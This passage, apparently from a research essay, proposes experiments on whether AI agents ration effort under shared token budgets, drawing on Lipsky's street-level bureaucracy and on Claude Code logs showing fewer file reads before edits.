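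Researchers could give an agent 20 benefit applications to assess, with 20 more to follow. In one version, each batch has its own budget of 100,000 tokens. In the other, the two batches share 200,000, so tokens saved on the first can be used on the second. If the agent assesses the first batch less thoroughly when the budget is shared, it is rationing in Lipsky's sense. An agent with a fixed habit of brevity should assess that batch the same way in both versions. The rationing could still come from training, which may have taught the agent to share a budget.

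The budget model gives a more exact prediction. Suppose the agent can request only five thorough checks for a batch of 20 applications, and sees the gain from each check beforehand. It should spread the checks fairly evenly if the gains are similar, and save them if a few applications are likely to matter much more than the rest. Multiplying all the gains by ten shouldn't change how often it checks. If the agent checks more often just because the gains are larger, it isn't budgeting in the way that Pokharel and colleagues describe.

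Lipsky's point that demand grows to meet supply, as traffic does on the Long Island Expressway, could be tested on agents as context windows grow and tokens get cheaper. If a tight budget causes omissions, a bigger one should lower the omission rate on a fixed set of tasks. In everyday use, the rate may hardly fall, because people respond by giving agents bigger jobs. If both rates fell by the same amount, Lipsky's point would not apply. If neither fell, a fixed habit would be the more likely explanation for the omissions.

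The experiments on the model cases did not test these predictions. Agent in a Bottle comes closest because its items share a budget, but Sonthalia and colleagues varied whether the harness enforced the limit rather than whether the items shared it. Pokharel and colleagues' data are about human caseworkers. In the Claude Code logs, one user went from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more in the same months that Claude began reading fewer files before each edit. Demand may have grown to meet supply, but this is one user's workload, and the logs don't show whether the extra sessions were related to the drop in reading.
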